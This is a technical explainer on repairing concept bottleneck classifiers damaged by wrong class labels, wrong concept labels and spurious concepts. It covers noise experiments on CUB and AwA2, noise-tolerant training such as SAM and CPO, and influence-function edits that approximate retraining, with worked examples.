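# Correcting Mislabelled Data, Spurious Concepts and Concept Annotation Errors in Trained Models Without Full Retraining

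## Models that reason through named concepts, and the faults in their training data

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts human-readable properties, such as "black wing" or "webbed feet", and then predicts a class, such as "crow", from those properties alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form, though face and animal recognisers from 2009 already used the idea. A person can see which properties led to a prediction and can correct them. However, the training data has far more room for error, because each picture needs a recorded value for every property as well as a class. Wrong records, and properties that merely happen to accompany a class, damage the trained model. Researchers have since proposed several ways to repair this damage without retraining the model from scratch.

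### From photograph to class

Take a photograph of a crow on a lawn. The concept predictor, *g*, is a neural network that turns the pixels into one score per concept. The label predictor, *f*, turns those scores into a class. It is usually linear, which means that it multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. A toy model with three concepts and two classes might have these (invented) weights:

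| Concept | Weight for "crow" | Weight for "gull" |
|---|---|---|
| black wing | +2 | −2 |
| webbed feet | −2 | +2 |
| water in the background | −1 | +4 |

If *g* outputs 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for the crow on the lawn, "crow" gets a score of 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 and "gull" gets −1.6, so the model predicts a crow. The term "bottleneck" refers to the fact that *f* receives only these three numbers from the photograph.

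Each training example *i* consists of an image *x*ᵢ, a class label *y*ᵢ and a concept label *c*ᵢⱼ for every concept *j*. Training uses two losses:

- concept loss: L_C = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ( *g*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), *c*ᵢⱼ )
- label loss: L_Y = Σᵢ ℓ( *f*(*g*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ )

Here ℓ is a penalty for disagreeing with the recorded answer, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives that answer less probability. Sequential training minimises L_C to obtain *g*, freezes it, and then minimises L_Y to obtain *f*. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise L_Y + λL_C, where the number λ sets how much the concepts count. (Koh and colleagues also tried an "independent" scheme, which fits *f* to the recorded concept labels instead of *g*'s outputs.)

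The training scheme determines which parts of the model a wrong class label can affect, and therefore which parts may need repair. Under sequential training, a wrong label cannot affect *g*, because *y* does not appear in L_C. Under joint training, it affects both *g* and *f*, and the label loss can also make the concept scores carry information that their names do not cover, which is called leakage. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024), one of the main works on repairing CBMs, assumes sequential training and a linear *f*.

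Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets that later work often reuses. CUB holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes after cleaning. OAI, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, holds 36,369 knee X-ray records with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and a four-level severity grade (0 to 3) to predict. On CUB the sequential model misclassified 24.3% of test photographs and the joint model 19.9%, against 17.5% for a network trained without concepts. On OAI the bottleneck did not increase the error. The typical error in the grade was 0.418 for both kinds of CBM and 0.441 for the ordinary network.

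### Where the concepts come from

Human annotators supplied the concept labels in both datasets, with varying care. For OAI, two radiologists read each X-ray for the overall grade, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, but a single reader judged most of the other features. In CUB, each label came from one crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and workers disagreed on such things as whether a belly was red or "rufous". Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with the majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, for example, every crow gets that label. The vote removes occasional mistakes but introduces some new errors, since males, females and young of one species can differ in plumage, and a wing may be out of sight in a given photograph.

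Labels of this kind are expensive, so much of the later work uses other models to produce them. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, filtered the answers, and scored every image against every remaining phrase with CLIP. CLIP, a vision-language model, places pictures and text in one shared space, so closeness between an image and a phrase can stand in for a concept label. Their model for ImageNet, a large general image collection, used 4,505 concepts, none of them labelled by a person.

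Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, started instead from an already trained network. For each concept, they gathered 50 pairs of images with and without it, fitted a linear boundary between the two sets in the network's hidden layer, and took the vector perpendicular to that boundary as the concept's direction. The images can come from another dataset. For HAM10000 and ISIC, two collections of skin-lesion images used to tell malignant growths from benign ones, they took eight concepts from a third dermatology dataset. A CLIP text vector can replace the example images, though they warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialist concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

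Labels can also come from object detectors that search for a named concept, or from yes-or-no questions put to a vision-language model, as *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes. Label quality depends heavily on the pairing of model and dataset. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine labels with human ones by precision (how often an assigned label is right) and recall (how many of the true labels the machine finds). On CUB, a set of bird photographs, CLIP had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.58, while the detector Grounding DINO reached 0.97 and 0.90. On CelebA, a set of some 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 facial attributes such as eyeglasses and hair colour, the same detector fell to 0.56 and 0.54. A compromise is to pay experts to label a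 small part of the data. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) spread expert labels from as little as 1% of the data to similar images, and got more accurate concepts than with vision-language supervision alone.

A worse problem than inaccurate labels is that the concepts may contribute nothing to the model's predictions. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many recent CBMs compute their concept scores as a linear function of a frozen network's features and then apply a linear *f*. Two successive linear maps are equivalent to one, so the model can behave like an ordinary classifier whatever the concepts are called. Such models scored above 85% on a 100-class version of ImageNet even with random strings of letters as concepts. Deleting a concept by name from such a model therefore gives little assurance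 of removing what the name describes.

Prototype models do not use named concepts. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, learns from class labels only and compares patches of a new image with stored patches from training images. *This looks like what?* (2025) describes how training first adjusts the network and the prototypes, then replaces each prototype with a training patch, and finally fits a linear layer that maps similarity scores to classes. A person has to look at a patch to work out what it stands for. These models have no concept labels that could be wrong, but a prototype can still be a patch of background, such as sea.

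### Correcting one prediction

Suppose that glare hides the colour of another crow's wing, and *g* outputs 0.1 for "black wing", 0.3 for "webbed feet" and 0 for water. "Crow" gets −0.4 and "gull" 0.4, so the model wrongly predicts "gull". In test-time intervention, a birdwatcher who can see that the wing is black changes 0.1 to 1 and *f* runs again. "Crow" now wins by 1.4 to −1.4. On OAI, Koh and colleagues found that replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their recorded values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The recorded values stood in for an expert's answers, so the result assumes an expert who makes no mistakes beyond those in the records.

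The correction changes one number for one photograph. It leaves the weights of *g* unchanged, so the next crow in glare will get the same bad score. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) stored each correction in a memory and reapplied it to inputs that the network represents similarly. On altered CUB images this raised class accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%, while fine-tuning the model reached 74.7%. The memory saves human effort but does not fix the concept predictor itself.

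Setting the concept scores to their true values does not fix every error. Suppose the crow is on a beach and *g* outputs 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, all close to correct. "Crow" gets 0.7 and "gull" gets 2.0. With perfect scores (1, 0 and 1), "crow" gets 1 and "gull" still wins with 2. The birdwatcher could get the right answer only by falsely marking water as absent. The repair has to change the weight of +4 that *f* learned from its training data.

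### Three faults in one table

The training data is like a table with a row for each photograph, a column for the class and a column for each concept. It can have three kinds of fault, and each requires a different edit.

When a class label is wrong, such as "gull" on a photograph of a crow, the remedy is to relabel the example or remove it. Hu and colleagues remove it, which suits poisoned or otherwise untrustworthy examples but also discards concept labels that may be correct. Relabelling keeps those concept labels and, under sequential training, does not change *g*.

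A **concept label** can be wrong even when the class label is right, as when "black wing" is marked absent for a bird that has one. Correcting that one entry keeps the rest of the row, which matters in medical imaging, where every case is expensive to collect. The correction affects both stages of the model, because changing *g* shifts its scores for every photograph and *f* then has to adapt to new inputs. Some errors come from how the labels were recorded. In OAI, radiologists assessed most of the clinical features only in participants who showed arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and researchers then entered zero for everyone else. A zero in that table can therefore mean either that the feature was absent or that nobody checked for it.

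A **spurious concept** can mislead the model even if every annotation for it is correct. Photographers find gulls by the sea, so "water in the background" predicts the gull class in this dataset but fails on a crow at the beach. The remedy is to delete the concept's whole column, which removes an output from the concept predictor *g* and an input from the label predictor *f*, changing the shape of both. Whether a concept is spurious is partly a matter of judgement. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) leaves the decision to a domain expert, who may keep a questionable concept that will remain reliable in practice.

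A spurious feature can also do harm without being one of the named concepts. Koh and colleagues pasted CUB birds onto new scenes so that each species had its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the pairing for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. This was still roughly double the bottleneck models' error on normal CUB photographs, and their error on individual concepts rose from about 3% to 7%. The dependence on background lay inside *g*, and the list had no background concept to delete.

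The usual benchmark for this problem is Waterbirds, a set of images of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds. In the training set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Average accuracy is a poor measure here. If 95% of the test images had matching backgrounds, a model that used only the background would score 95% overall but 0% on waterbirds over land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of class and background in the test set.

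### What "without full retraining" can cost

The phrase covers repairs of very different size. From cheapest to dearest, they run roughly as follows.

1. **Change activations at run time.** The operator sets a concept's score to zero, or removes a direction from a hidden layer, each time the model runs. The weights stay as they are. When *f* is linear, zeroing a score has the same effect as deleting that concept's weights from *f*, so this particular change can be made permanent for free.
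2. **Compute a weight update in closed form.** An influence function, a first-order estimate of how the trained weights would move if the data changed, gives the new weights in one calculation.
3. **Refit the last layer.** Only *f* learns again, from the scores that *g* already produces. Yuksekgonul and colleagues build their whole CBM at about this cost, since they never train the underlying network.
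4. **Fine-tune briefly.** Both parts continue training from their current weights on corrected data. Enouen and Galhotra do this after removing concepts, with the training examples reweighted and some images altered to weaken the spurious link.
5. **Train from scratch on the corrected data.** This is the retraining baseline, the result that the cheaper methods try to match.

The order is not strict. With *g*'s scores saved to disk, refitting a linear *f* takes little computation and may be faster than an influence calculation over the whole model, but it cannot repair a fault in *g*.

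Hu and colleagues compared closed-form edits with full retraining on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. After they changed one concept label per example in 3% of the examples, retraining took 85.56 minutes on CUB and 297.77 minutes on OAI, while their fastest edit took 0.65 and 2.36 minutes. On CUB, the edited model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.7963, nearly the same as the retrained model's 0.7971. The paper's text gives the edit time as 22–30% of the retraining time, but the reported timings show it was less than 1%.

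Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the usual reasons for avoiding a retrain: the computing cost for large models, the interruption to a running service, and privacy law, which can oblige an operator to remove particular people's data whenever they ask. The training data may also be gone, or the person who needs the repair may never have had it. Koh and colleagues, for instance, published their code but could not release the OAI data, which others must apply for. Refitting the last layer also requires the training data, as does Hu and colleagues' method, because its closed-form update of *f* sums over every training example. Someone who has only the weights can mostly just make run-time changes or delete weights by hand.

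When the data is available and the model is small, retraining is often the right choice. The longest retrain in Hu and colleagues' experiments, on CelebA, took just under six hours on one consumer graphics card. Oikarinen and colleagues built their label-free models in a few minutes to 20 hours on one older card, and in under four hours once they had saved the activations. An operator who finds one batch of bad labels in a model of that size can retrain overnight and get the actual retrained model instead of an approximation. Editing becomes worthwhile when corrections arrive every week, or when the underlying network is far larger than those in these experiments.

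## What wrong concept labels do to a model

Wrong concept labels can ruin a CBM's class predictions even when most of its concept predictions stay correct. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) showed this in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* using the CUB bird photographs, which are labelled with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "black wing". They flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. At a flip rate of 40%, the trained model still got 85.4% of concepts right on test photographs, but its species accuracy fell to 4.0%, from 74.3% with the original labels.

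### Flipping labels at random

Park and colleagues ran the same test on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. In both cases *g* was a standard image network and *f* was linear. They used independent training, which fits *f* to the recorded concept labels, so the flipped labels reached both parts directly. These are averages over three runs:

| Labels flipped | CUB: species correct | CUB: concepts correct | AwA2: animal correct | AwA2: concepts correct |
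|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% | 75.3% |

A 10% flip rate lowered accuracy by almost 17 points on CUB and one point on AwA2. The amount of data probably explains much of the gap. AwA2 has about 750 photographs per animal, while CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so random errors have little chance to average out. In *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), which trains concept models across several separate data holders, class accuracy stayed within 3.2 points of the clean result in every setting with 30% of concept labels corrupted. CUB is therefore close to a worst case, and its losses are not a reliable guide to other datasets.

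Wrong class labels did much less harm than wrong concept labels. Park and colleagues replaced class labels with random other classes at the same rates, and found that concept errors alone lowered accuracy nearly as much as both kinds of error together. They point out that a linear *f* has little capacity to memorise odd examples. Independent training also doesn't use class labels to train *g*. At a 40% error rate, about 18 of a species' 30 photographs keep the right class label and the other 12 are scattered over 199 other species, so the right label is still by far the most common. The margin would be much smaller if all the errors gave the same wrong species.

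### Why 85% of concepts right is not enough

Concept accuracy on CUB looks high because most birds lack most of the listed features. Debole and colleagues report in *Concepts Worth Having* that only 20% of CUB's concept labels are positive. A model that marked every concept absent would score about 80%, so the 85.4% scored by the model trained at 40% flips is only a little better. That model makes about 16 mistakes per photograph among the 112 concepts, compared with about 4 for the model trained on the original labels.

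These mistakes are concentrated in a minority of concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average across all concepts, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible by this definition. At 40% flips, the model's accuracy was 39.6% on susceptible concepts, which is worse than random guessing, and 98.6% on the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in *f* were all susceptible, so the errors fall on the features that identify the species. Mostly the same concepts failed when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips, so chance does not explain the pattern.

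Park and colleagues suggest two causes: some concepts are ambiguous, and some are rare. Rarity fits the numbers well, because if heavy noise pushes a model towards answering "absent", the model will be right about the four-fifths of features that a bird lacks and wrong about many of those it has.

The arithmetic for a rare concept shows how quickly its labels become useless. Let π be the share of photographs that truly show the concept and γ the flip rate. Then

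- share labelled "present": π(1 − γ) + (1 − π)γ
- share of those labels that are right: π(1 − γ) / [π(1 − γ) + (1 − π)γ]

If 50 of 1,000 photographs show a concept (π = 5%) and the flip rate is 20%, 40 of the 50 keep their "present" label and 190 of the other 950 gain one by mistake. Of the resulting 230 photographs labelled "present" (23% of the total), only 40, about 17%, show the concept. When half the photographs show the concept, the same flip rate leaves 80% of the "present" labels correct.

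A prevalence of 5% is realistic for CUB. Koh and colleagues cut its 312 attributes to 112 by keeping those present in at least 10 of the 200 species, so the rarest of those kept have a prevalence of about 5%. Flipping 20% of the labels does not erase the signal completely, because 80% of birds with the feature are still labelled as having it, compared with 20% of birds without it. A network could still learn the difference from enough photographs, but the rarest CUB concepts have only about 300 true examples.

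Joint training preserves species accuracy better than sequential or independent training, but not because it learns the concepts well. At 40% flips on CUB, the jointly trained model named 50.1% of species correctly, against 6.1% under sequential training and 4.0% under independent training. Yet it got only 57.3% of concepts right, when answering "absent" every time would have scored 80%. The likely explanation is that species information leaked into the concept scores. Three newer CBM designs that Park and colleagues tested behaved similarly, with 54% to 56% of species and 60% to 62% of concepts correct. These models are usable as classifiers, but their concepts are not reliable explanations, and correcting them by name is unlikely to help much.

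### The limit of correcting concepts by hand

Test-time intervention bypasses *g*, so a model that receives the true value of every concept reveals how good its *f* is. Park and colleagues measured this on CUB, along with cheaper interventions that correct only five or ten concepts:

| Labels flipped in training | No correction | 5 at random | 5 most uncertain | 10 most uncertain | All concepts |
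|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 75.6% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% | 82.0% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.7% | 53.1% |

When 30% of the concept labels were flipped, correcting every predicted concept raised accuracy from 23.3% to 89.4%. Most of the damage was therefore in the concept predictor *g*, and the label predictor *f* was still usable. At 40%, *f* failed too. Even with every concept corrected, the model was less accurate than the clean model without any corrections.

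This happens because the flipped labels affect the weights that *f* learned. At a 40% flip rate, a feature that a species has is marked "present" in 60% of its training rows, and a feature that it lacks is marked "present" in 40%. The average difference between having and lacking a feature therefore shrinks from 1 to 0.2 (in general, to 1 − 2γ, where γ is the flip rate). *f* has to learn 22,400 weights, one for each pair of concept and species, from fewer than 6,000 photographs, so many weights end up reflecting accidental flips.

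Park and colleagues traced this for one bird, Le Conte's sparrow. With 20% of concept labels flipped, its five most influential concepts kept roughly their original order. At 40%, "grey back" had almost no weight left, and irrelevant concepts had gained large weights. A birdwatcher who correctly marked the grey back would then barely change the prediction.

Under sequential training, *f* learns from *g*'s bad scores instead of from the flipped labels, and a correction can go wrong in another way. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that if the score for "curved beak" tracks the look of the whole species, *f* learns to treat it as evidence of species. When a person looks at the beak and enters a 1, that number has a different meaning from the scores *f* learned to use.

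The 99.8% ceiling is also largely due to how CUB's labels were made. The majority vote gave all birds of one species the same row of concepts, so a fully corrected row in effect identifies the species. When Saralajew and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the concepts annotators marked in each photograph, the best one reached 37.5%. An expert who entered only what was visible would probably fall well short of 99.8%, even with a clean model.

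The "most uncertain" columns in the table are for a method of choosing which concepts to correct when the number of corrections is limited. For each concept, the method computes the entropy of the predicted probability *ĉ*, −*ĉ* log *ĉ* − (1 − *ĉ*) log(1 − *ĉ*), which is highest when *ĉ* is 0.5. The person then corrects the concepts with the highest entropy first. Among the susceptible concepts, those with higher entropy tended to have lost more accuracy. Picking the most susceptible concepts directly works even better, and one correction can add around ten points at flip rates of 20% or 30%. But finding them requires a clean model for comparison, and having that model would make the repair unnecessary.

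This assumes that the person is right. When Park and colleagues entered some wrong values on purpose, a few did little harm to the model trained on clean labels, but models trained on flipped labels lost considerably more performance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests the case where people get 10% or 20% of their answers wrong. For some of the models compared, it softens each answer to match the error rate, entering 0.9 instead of 1 when one answer in ten is wrong.

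### How wrong labels arise, and how common they are

Random flips only approximate the errors that people and machines make. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates human labelling error into parts due to the item, the annotator and the circumstances. In CUB, for example, a belly's colour may fall between red and rufous, a worker may habitually mark every reddish belly as red, or a tired worker may make random slips, which are the errors that random flips imitate best.

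Saralajew and colleagues compared CUB's standard concept labels, which are set for each species by majority vote, with the annotations of individual photographs. The two matched for about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations marked as certain raised the match to just 84%, so doubtful answers are not the main cause of the mismatches. Many arise because the vote ignores differences in plumage within a species and features hidden in a particular photograph. Others are annotator errors, such as marking a tail in a photograph that shows only a head. In almost two-thirds of the mismatches, the species label was "absent" for a feature the annotator had marked as present.

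Both sets of labels contain mistakes, so the 18% mismatch is not an error rate for either. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defends the vote because it improves overall performance. But it warns that the vote can make a model less fair, since birds that look different from most of their species always get the wrong concepts.

A mismatch of this size does little harm to species accuracy, whereas random flips at a similar rate cut it to about 50%. This is because the vote makes the same mistake for every bird of a species, so the row still identifies the species and *f* can use it. However, the mismatch does distort what the concepts mean. A model that predicted exactly what annotators saw in each photograph would score about 82% against the voted labels. To reach 96.5%, as Park and colleagues' clean model did, a model must predict what is typical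 of the species whether or not it is visible. Experiments that inject flips and later undo them therefore return the model to labels that were already wrong for many photographs.

Training can also make correct labels wrong. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point to random cropping, which most image training uses. A crop may cut off a bird's tail while the tail's colour is still labelled "present".

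Machine annotators also make errors, at rates that depend on how people use them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gave a multimodal language model 25 photographs for each of 293 CUB attributes. Its answers matched the human labels 65.9% of the time when it had only the attribute's name, and 69.5% when it also had example images. Showing it one photograph at a time instead of a grid of 25 raised the match to 74.0%, but for a dataset the size of ImageNet, this would raise the cost from $370 to $9,250. Some of the mismatches are surely errors in CUB's labels.

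Vision-language models make more labelling errors on unfamiliar images. Debole and colleagues tested three of these models on Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects. CLIP did best overall, but only 32% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it found only 30% of the true ones. On CUB, 92% of the labels LLaVA assigned were correct, but it missed about a third of the features present. Flipping labels symmetrically does not reproduce this imbalance between missed and false labels.

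Park and colleagues also had ChatGPT fill in CUB's concepts once for each species. They report only 21.8% agreement with the human labels. This figure probably measures overlap among the features marked present, because marking every feature absent would match about 80% of the entries. Even so, a CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels reached 68.5% accuracy, 5.8 points below the one trained on human labels. As with the majority vote, the errors were the same for every bird of a species.

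Class accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect bad concept labels. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues report that on CUB, a label-free CBM had a class F1 of 0.67, almost equal to the 0.69 of a CBM trained on all the human labels, but its concept F1 was 0.48, against 0.86 for the CBM trained on human labels.

*Federated Concept-Based Models* found that wrong labels did more harm than missing ones, because they mislead the model rather than just giving it less to learn from. If someone doubts a label but cannot check it, removing it may therefore be better than keeping it.

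### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some researchers leave the labels alone and change the training so that errors matter less. This has an obvious attraction, since nobody has to find the errors first. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights that still fit the data after a small change. If L is the training loss and *w* the weights, SAM solves

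min over *w* of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(*w* + ε) ]

Each training step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Park and colleagues show that, for a simplified two-layer CBM, this acts like a penalty on large weights and activations, which makes individual wrong labels harder to memorise.

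The gains on CUB were small. SAM raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% flips and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. The gain was larger with no flips, from 74.3% to 79.0%, which suggests that SAM mostly improves training in general rather than specifically counteracting label errors. With a vision transformer as *g*, the gain at 20% flips was much larger, from 31.1% to 47.3%. Symmetric cross-entropy, a rival method that limits the penalty for disagreeing with a label, did about as well as SAM at 30% flips (27.0% against 26.6%).

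Penaloza and colleagues changed the concept loss itself. Their Concept Preference Optimization (CPO) borrows from a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. It treats the recorded labels *c* as merely better than a set of labels *c*′ drawn at random from the model's own predictions:

L_CPO = −E[ log σ( log( π(*c*|*x*) / π₀(*c*|*x*) ) − log( π(*c*′|*x*) / π₀(*c*′|*x*) ) ) ]

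Here π(*c*|*x*) is the probability that the concept predictor gives to labels *c* for image *x*, π₀ is a prior (a starting guess about the labels), E is the average over the data and the random draws, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a uniform prior and a single concept, the loss is constant when the drawn label matches the recorded one, so the model does not change. When the labels differ, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label.

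If the model gives the recorded label a probability of *p*, a mismatch occurs with probability 1 − *p*. The average pull towards that label is therefore (1 − *p*)², compared with 1 − *p* under cross-entropy. Penaloza and colleagues prove from this that wrong labels disturb CPO's gradient less. But the proof alone does not explain why CPO should resist errors, because it compares absolute sizes and CPO also weakens the pull of correct labels. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 10%, CPO reduces that label's pull only from 0.9 to 0.81. For a correct label with a probability of 90%, it reduces the pull from 0.1 to 0.01.

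The experiments are more persuasive. On CUB with no added errors, CPO raised the species accuracy of jointly trained CBMs from 75.3% to 80.0%. Penaloza and colleagues then flipped labels according to the annotators' stated confidence, from 10% of those marked as certain to 40% of the least certain. The ordinary model scored 73.3% and the CPO model 79.3%. This test was much gentler than Park and colleagues' uniform flips, since the ordinary model lost only two points, and CPO had most of its lead before any labels were flipped. CPO also kept more accuracy than cross-entropy under uniform flips of 10% to 40%. On CelebA with no added errors, CPO raised class accuracy from 28.3% to 31.0% but made the concept predictions slightly worse.

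Applying SAM or CPO to a finished model requires more training, which requires the data. Uncertainty-ranked intervention works on a finished model without more training, but a person has to repeat it for every photograph, and its benefit depends on *f*'s weights being sound.

Penaloza and colleagues came closest to a repair when they updated a trained CBM with new concept labels. They trained a model on a quarter of CUB, then continued training with only concept labels from the other three quarters to simulate expert interventions. With a uniform prior, the model did worse when given more concepts per photograph, probably because *g* drifted away from the scores *f* had learned to use. Using the earlier model as the prior π₀ kept *g* closer to its old behaviour and prevented this. The procedure adds correct labels but does not remove the influence of old wrong ones. Its advantage over cross-entropy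 also shrank when the starting model came from ordinary training.

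## Estimating what retraining would have produced

Closed-form edits of CBMs use influence functions, which estimate how the trained weights would shift if the training data changed. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. The estimates are accurate for simple models and small changes, but they have often matched actual retraining poorly for deep networks, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

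### Deriving the update

Take a model with a single adjustable number, θ. Training picks the θ that minimises the total loss Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*. At the lowest point the slope of the total is zero, so the slopes of the individual losses cancel out:

Σᵢ ℓᵢ′(θ̂) = 0

Here θ̂ is the trained value. Each example pulls θ towards the value that suits it best, and training ends where the pulls balance.

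Removing example *m* leaves slopes that add up to −ℓₘ′(θ̂) instead of zero, so θ has to move by some amount Δ to bring the sum back to zero. The second derivative of the total loss, H = Σᵢ ℓᵢ″(θ̂), is the rate at which the sum of slopes changes as θ moves, so moving θ by Δ changes the sum by about HΔ. Setting −ℓₘ′(θ̂) + HΔ = 0 gives Δ = ℓₘ′(θ̂)/H. This is a step of Newton's method for solving equations, except that, as a shortcut, H still includes the removed example.

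A real model has many weights. The slope becomes a gradient *g*ₘ, which lists one slope per weight, and H becomes the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. Dividing by H becomes multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹. The three updates are:

- remove example *m*: θ̂ + H⁻¹*g*ₘ
- add example *m*: θ̂ − H⁻¹*g*ₘ
- change the label of example *m*: θ̂ − H⁻¹(*g*ₘ,new − *g*ₘ,old)

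The signs follow from the direction of the gradient, which points towards higher loss. Adding an example moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, hence the minus. Removing an example undoes this, so the weights move back along that gradient. Changing a label removes the old version of the example and adds the new one. Hu and colleagues apply the label-change formula to a CBM's concept predictor by summing the difference over all corrected concept labels, and then edit the label predictor separately.

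The influence function is the derivative of the trained weights with respect to ε, an extra weight on example *m* in the total loss. At ε = 0, it equals −H⁻¹*g*ₘ. Adding the example means ε = 1 and removing it means ε = −1, so each update extrapolates linearly from an infinitely small change to a whole example. If the loss is averaged over N examples, the steps are ±1/N instead, as in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

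Multiplying the weight change by the gradient of a prediction or test loss estimates the effect on that quantity. This gives each training example a single score, which people use to rank suspect data. Most accuracy tests check these scores rather than edited weights, which are harder to get right. If every estimate is 30% too small, the ranking stays the same, but an edit based on those estimates leaves 30% of the fault in place.

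### A worked example with ten labels

Suppose ten photographs are labelled 1 or 0 for "black wing", and four of the labels are 1. The whole model is one number θ, fitted with the squared loss ℓᵢ = ½(θ − *c*ᵢ)², where *c*ᵢ is the label of photograph i. Each loss has slope θ − *c*ᵢ and second derivative 1. The slopes sum to zero when θ equals the mean label, so θ̂ = 0.40. The second derivatives sum to H = 10.

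Flipping one label from 0 to 1 moves that example's slope from 0.4 to −0.6, a change of −1. The estimate is 0.40 − (−1)/10 = 0.50, which is exactly the new mean. Removing one positive label gives an estimate of 0.40 + (−0.6)/10 = 0.34, while the true mean of the other nine is 3/9, or about 0.333.

| Change to the data | Influence estimate | Retrained value |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one label from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
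| Add one positive | 0.46 | 0.455 |
| Remove one positive | 0.34 | 0.333 |
| Remove three positives | 0.22 | 0.143 |

The estimate for three removals is poor because it uses the curvature from all ten examples. With seven examples left, H should be 7, and dividing by 7 gives the right answer, 0.40 − 1.8/7 = 0.143. The influence function still divides by 10. For a mean, when a fraction α of the data is removed, the estimated change is only 1 − α of the true change, which is 90% for one label in ten and 70% for three. When examples are added, the estimate overshoots the true change.

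The estimate for the flipped label was exact because the second derivative of the loss is 1 whatever the label is, so relabelling does not change H. The estimate is almost as accurate with cross-entropy, where the same flip gives 0.503 if the model computes its probability from a raw score, as classifiers do. Influence functions are therefore better suited to correcting a label than to deleting an example.

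Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, studied the version with updated curvature, which they call the Newton approximation. It is exact for any quadratic loss, but it requires inverting a new Hessian for each group of examples considered for removal. This takes a lot of computation when comparing thousands of groups, but much less for a single planned edit. A linear label predictor for CUB has 22,400 weights, so its Hessian takes about 2 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer can invert it again after a deletion.

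### What changes in a deep network

A linear label predictor with a penalty on large weights has a convex loss with a single minimum. A deep concept predictor's loss has many local minima, and training usually stops before reaching one. The loss may be flat in some directions in weight space, in which case the Hessian H has no inverse. It may curve downwards in others, where the formula moves the weights the wrong way. H is also impractically large. For ResNet-50, a common image network with 25.5 million weights, it would have 650 trillion entries and take up about 2.6 petabytes.

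Damping limits the step in flat directions by replacing H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Consider a gradient of size 1. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the undamped step is 1,000, and λ = 0.1 reduces it to about 10. In a direction with curvature 10, the step hardly changes, from 0.100 to 0.099. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that damping amounts to a penalty on moving away from the current weights. Damping assumes that the corrected model lies close to the faulty one.

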